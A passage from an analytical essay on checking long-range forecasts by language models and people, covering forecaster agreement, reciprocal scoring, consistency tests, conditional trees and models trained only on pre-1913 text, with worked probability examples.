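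This agreement is stronger evidence the more independently the forecasters worked. Suppose two forecasters each have a 70% chance of being roughly right, and otherwise give one of ten equally likely wrong answers. If they work independently, both are right 49% of the time and both give the same wrong answer 0.9% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time (0.49/0.499). If they always use the same evidence and reasoning, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time. If they use the same evidence and reasoning half the time and work independently otherwise, they are right 79% of the time when they agree.

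The two AI forecasts are probably far from independent, because their language models learned from much of the same text and both forecasters search the same web. The human superforecaster is more independent, but she would have read about the same failed vaccines. FutureSearch called the goal an extremely high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, so if all three left out the possibility of such acceleration, their forecasts could be too low for the same reason. Human and AI forecasters shared this kind of mistake on the Millennium Prize Problems.

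Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If the two systems had given 7% and 40%, at least one would have been badly wrong, and the leader would have known it from the two forecasts alone. A second opinion is a good way to catch a misread question or a missed source. Once the forecasters agree, looking for an assumption they share is more useful than asking a third system built in the same way.

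### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Forecasters also need a reason to work hard on questions that nobody will score. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong records into two separate groups and paying each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. The smaller the squared gap between the prediction and that median, the larger the prize. The organisers can pay within days, even if the question is about the next century. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, this might produce honest forecasts because the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy.

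Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could converge on more than one answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next hundred years. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The lazy answers no longer win if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and if all three expect serious work to lead to the same number. The method therefore depends on recruiting people who care about accuracy regardless of the prize.

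To test it, the researchers asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases, temperatures and the price of oil. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups and added 17 superforecasters, who competed for accuracy prizes. The table shows error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower numbers are better.

| Group | People | Median error | Median time spent |
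|---|---|---|---|
| Control: prizes drawn at random | 433 | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Prizes for matching the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Prizes for matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

People who tried to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as people who tried to match the outcome, and both groups beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, those trying to match the superforecasters did slightly worse than the other group.

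This is good evidence that people will work for such a prize, but it doesn't fully test the method. The superforecasters were trying to match real outcomes, so the people predicting their forecasts had a target tied to the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, points out that this is closer to scoring people against a trusted stand-in for the outcome. In true reciprocal scoring, each group tries to predict the other group's guess. The forecasts were also for less than a month ahead, so the experiment couldn't show whether the method works for distant events.

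In the second experiment, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US Covid deaths, first with no sudden change in policy and then under each of 13 policies introduced immediately. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies by how many lives they would save in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. The forecasters expected a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, with a median forecast of more than 40,000.

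Nobody can observe how many people would have died in 2020 under a different policy, so Karger and colleagues compared the forecasters' rankings of policies with later research. The two agreed only in part. Like the forecasters, other studies found weak effects from contact tracing and from banning only large gatherings. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several studies found weak evidence for such orders. The order in the question was, however, stricter than most real ones.

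The forecasts of total deaths did resolve. The median forecast across both teams was 280,000 deaths in 2020, but about 379,000 people died. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The 2020 toll was within the range the forecasters had considered plausible, but most of them forecast too few deaths in both years, and a prize for matching the other team gave them no reason to correct a mistake both teams shared.

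The prize can even pay someone to repeat a mistake they have noticed. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares partly about the truth, with weight α, and partly about the prize, with weight π. The best forecast to submit is then

f = (α × own estimate + π × expected forecast of the others) / (α + π).

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth. The forecaster should submit (10% + 4 × 1%) / 5 = 2.8%. In the researchers' model, everyone's information is right on average, so this conflict never arises. That assumption is in doubt on unprecedented questions. After the Covid exercise, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey admitted sometimes reporting something other than their exact beliefs, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

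The same problem affects private information. A forecaster who reads an important article in a little-known language gains nothing from using it if the other team hasn't seen it. The researchers recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Sharing helps with facts that many people could find, but not with an unusual insight that most of the group would reject, which may be what a forecast of an unprecedented event needs. Copies of one language model could also earn nearly perfect scores for predicting each other while all being wrong.

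The 2022 existential risk tournament also rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* compares how well they did this with their own forecasts. The fifth of superforecasters who predicted others best put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This is weak evidence that the sceptics are right. People who understood both sides may have tended to become sceptics, but people also often assume that others think as they do. Someone near the middle who assumes this will predict the group well, while someone at 32% will predict it badly.

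In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues recommend treating such measures "warily, as imperfect proxies". They suggest also asking people to predict other forecasters' answers to every question that takes years to resolve. Once enough of these questions have resolved, researchers could check whether those who predicted their peers well also predicted the outcomes well. That would be much better evidence than the June 2021 experiment, but it would take years to collect.

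### Testing whether probabilities fit together

Probabilities have to obey certain rules whatever the outcome, so a leader can check today whether an AI forecaster's answers break them. If the forecaster gives a rival a 5% chance of gaining a lasting military advantage by 2040 and a 4% chance of gaining one by 2045, at least one answer is wrong, because anything that happens by 2040 has also happened by 2045.

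Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a model that puts both the Democrats and the Republicans at 60% to win a presidential election. Someone who sells a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, making at least 20 cents whoever wins. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. The mistake also shows up in the Brier score, where lower is better. If one of the two parties is certain to win, the pair of forecasts scores (0.4² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.26 whichever party it is, while forecasting 50% for each would score 0.25. The forecasts can therefore be shown to be wrong before anyone knows who will win.

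Paleka and colleagues turned ten such rules into automatic tests. One test checks whether an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Another uses the rule for conditional forecasts:

P(push) × P(treaty if push) = P(push and treaty).

A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of a push for a treaty, and an 8% chance that such a push would succeed, must give a 0.8% chance to both happening. If the same forecaster says 3% when asked for that probability directly, at least one of the three answers is wrong, though this check doesn't show which.

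The researchers ran these tests on several language models, using questions that had resolved in summer 2024, and compared each model's inconsistency with its forecasting error, measured by Brier score. The correlation between error and inconsistency on the conditional rule was 0.92 for questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 0.71 for questions written from news articles. Other rules were much less useful. For the rule about an event and its opposite, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where more inconsistent models tended to be more accurate.

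Some of this correlation exists because better models do better at everything. Error rates on MMLU, the academic test, correlated with forecasting error at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets, while the combined consistency scores correlated with it at between 0.49 and 0.85. Consistency therefore seems to add some information about forecasting error beyond a general measure of ability, but there were too few models to say how much.

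Even OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed the consistency test on more than half the pairs of an event and its opposite. A pair counted as a failure if the model's probabilities were at least as inconsistent as two that add up to 110%.

Newer models do better, at least on simple problems. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short records, such as a machine's inspection log, and asked how likely an outcome was. In separate conversations, Potash then asked for the pieces from which to calculate the same probability:

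P(outcome) = Σ P(cause) × P(outcome if that cause).

For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer and the calculated one differed by less than two percentage points on average. Within each model's answers, larger gaps tended to come with larger errors, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. A leader can therefore use the gap to judge which of a forecaster's answers to distrust, as well as which forecasters. But even when the gap was very small, answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had an average error equivalent to about six percentage points for a probability near 50%.

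The models are less consistent on real forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's share prices. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a price would fall slightly and a 38% chance that it would rise slightly, but an 82% chance, rather than 78%, that it would do one or the other. The models ranked almost the same by consistency as by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. However, the wording mattered a lot, and adding irrelevant details could make a model's inconsistency ten times worse. The same could happen with a leader's briefing, which contains many details, some of them surely irrelevant.

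Andrews and Sarkar also explain why a consistent forecaster may still be useless. Someone who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% breaks no rule of probability. A forecaster who gives everything a 50% chance breaks some rules but still passes several of the tests, including the one for an event and its opposite, as Paleka and colleagues point out. The four invented sets of beliefs about a push for a treaty are all consistent, so a president can't use consistency to choose between them. Nor can a leader use it to choose between estimates of 3% and 0.38% for the chance of extinction, if the people who gave those figures have thought them through.

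Making a forecaster more consistent may not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to obey one or two of the rules. The model became more consistent on those rules, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy did not reliably improve.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success. They generated related questions for each ForecastBench question, collected an AI forecaster's answers and reasoning, and trained a second model to reconcile them. Inconsistency fell by 82–90%, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the forecaster's reasoning, the gain in accuracy was only 2.7%. When they instead asked a model without this training to reconcile the answers, it made them perfectly consistent but about 4% less accurate.

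The successful model was trained partly by rewarding accuracy on questions that had resolved, so it had evidence about which of two conflicting forecasts was more likely to be right. For questions about 2045, developers would have to assume that whatever settles conflicts between forecasts well over a few months also does so over twenty years. To help researchers study somewhat longer horizons, Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency tests on questions due to resolve by 2028. After that, researchers can check whether the most consistent models were also the most accurate.

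### Near-term signs of a long-term outcome

A leader can also look for events in the next few years that would change a long-range forecast. The search for cruxes between AI sceptics and worried experts was one attempt at this. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe a more general procedure:

1. Ask experts how likely the distant outcome is, in this case human extinction caused by AI before 2100.
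2. Ask them for earlier events, each with at least a 10% chance, that would greatly change their answer. Some of these events may depend on others, which gives the tree its branches.
3. Rewrite the events as questions with precise rules for resolving them.
4. Ask forecasters how likely each event is, and what they would think about the distant outcome if it did or didn't happen.
5. Rank the questions by how much the answer should change the forecasters' minds on average.

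The last step accounts for both the size of the change and the probability of the event. A question scores badly if the event would be shocking but almost certainly won't happen, or if it is likely but would change little.

The researchers interviewed 24 people, wrote 75 questions and had eight superforecasters rate them. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, their questions were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. One of the best was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would take away important rights on a large scale, for example by preventing at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election.

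Despite the ninefold difference, even the higher scores were low. On a scale where 100% is the most forecasters could learn from an answer, that question scored 3.55%, and the best platform question scored 0.28%. The highest score was 6.34%, for a question about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050. The eight raters were relatively sceptical about AI risk, and they estimated how far they would change their own minds. Nobody knows yet whether they will change them that much when the events happen. The researchers suggest checking this from 2030.

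Even forecasters who update as promised may be updating by the wrong amount. Suppose a country has halted its AI training, and its leader believes there is a 4% chance that a rival gains a lasting military advantage by 2045. An adviser proposes watching whether the rival has clearly the best AI systems by 2029. The adviser thinks there is a 60% chance of seeing this if the rival is on course for a lasting advantage, and a 15% chance if it isn't. These figures are invented. If the sign appears, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives

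(0.04 × 0.60) / (0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.15) = 0.024 / 0.168 = 14.3%.

If it doesn't appear, the same rule gives 0.016 / 0.832, or 1.9%. The leader now knows, well before 2045, what to watch for and what to conclude from it.

But the result depends on the 60% estimate. A second adviser might think that technical leads come and go, and that the sign would appear only 20% of the time even if the rival were on course for a lasting advantage. The same calculation would then raise the probability from 4% to just 5.3%. The leader may need to respond very differently to 14% and 5%.

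As with the steps towards a nuclear war, the advisers' track records won't settle this. The first adviser gives the sign a 16.8% chance of appearing and the second gives it 15.2%, so their scores on the 2029 question will be almost the same. Nobody can score their views of the link between the sign and the outcome before 2045.

A tree is still better than a 4% forecast on its own, because it shows the leader which judgment the forecast depends on. The leader can ask historians how long past technical leads have lasted, or commission work on that question alone. The tree replaces one judgment that nobody can check with several, including a few that people can check soon.

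### Asking a model from 1913 about the twentieth century

Researchers can't fairly test today's language models on long-range forecasts of past events, because the training data includes the outcomes. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a model only on text written before a certain date. A model trained only on text written up to 1913 could forecast the 1920s, 1930s and 1940s, and researchers could immediately score those forecasts over horizons too long for any forecasting tournament.

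Such models now exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists several others. Ranke-4B is a set of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and TypewriterLM was trained only on English text from before 1913. ChronoGPT has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024, so its earliest version could be tested on events up to about 25 years ahead. ChronoGPT was designed to remove later knowledge from forecasts, though not for strategic questions in particular.

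The first step is to check that the training data contains no text from after the model's cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests TypewriterLM and similar models on 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. A model should have information about events before its cutoff and none about events after it. As expected, descriptions of later events were generally harder for the models to predict. But a model that retained little from its training would also do badly on later events, so a poor result there is evidence against leakage only if the model does well on earlier events. The test measures what information a model has, and a model could pass it and still forecast very badly.

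The other approach is to make a modern model reason as if it were living in the past. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, asked models to imagine a date about a year before a large company takeover and name three firms the buyer might want. Takeovers are hard to predict, so a model that often names the right firm is probably remembering it. Merchant and Levy then found activity patterns inside the models linked to paying attention to dates. Strengthening these patterns made the models use later knowledge much less often.

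Merchant and Levy don't consider the method a complete solution. Strengthening the patterns too far made the models worse in general. The method also did not reliably change the models' answers to the prediction-market questions that Merchant and Levy had used to find the patterns. A leader's questions are more like these, which have a few fixed answers, than like an open request for takeover targets.

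Models trained only on old text have a different problem, which is that much less digitised text survives from before 1913 than a modern model is trained on. TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and Ranke-4B on 80 billion. Merchant and Levy describe date-restricted models as undertrained and much smaller than leading models. If one of them failed to foresee the First World War, the cause might be its limited ability rather than the difficulty of the question. A success would be more interesting, but it would be hard to tell how much better a modern AI forecaster with search tools would do.

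There are also few great breaks with the past to test on. Suppose researchers found six independent ones since 1913, and a model had given serious warning of three. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from 12% to 88%. Hundreds of questions about the Second World War wouldn't narrow that interval much, because they would mostly test whether the model had predicted that one war.

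Hindsight can bias even those few cases. A researcher who asks a 1913 model about a European war has already singled out the danger that mattered. A fairer test would take questions from what people were arguing about in 1913, including wars that never happened and inventions that never worked. It would also reveal false alarms. A model that predicts a catastrophe every decade will look accurate if researchers ask it only about catastrophes that happened.

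Despite these limits, replaying the past is the only check here that compares long-range forecasts with what happened. With enough questions, it could show how fast accuracy falls over 5, 10 and 25 years on many subjects, whereas Tetlock's study covered two. It would be less useful for judging how forecasters handle a new technology that changes everything at once, because there are so few historical examples.

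### Matching the checks to the gaps

The table lists each check alongside the differences between tournament questions and strategic ones. Game replays can test causal forecasts in a simulated world and would complement all of these checks.

| Check | Difference it addresses | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between forecasters | The lack of an early outcome, but only by catching careless or unstable answers | Errors that the forecasters share |
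| Reciprocal scoring | The lack of any outcome to reward, including on causal questions | Whether the group's median is right |
| Consistency tests | The lack of an outcome, especially for linked and conditional forecasts | Whether a consistent set of forecasts is true |
| Conditional trees | The long horizon, by adding steps that resolve sooner | How strongly each step is linked to the final outcome |
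| Models with early cutoffs | The long horizon and, in a few cases, the lack of precedents | Whether the results apply to stronger models and to future breaks with the past |
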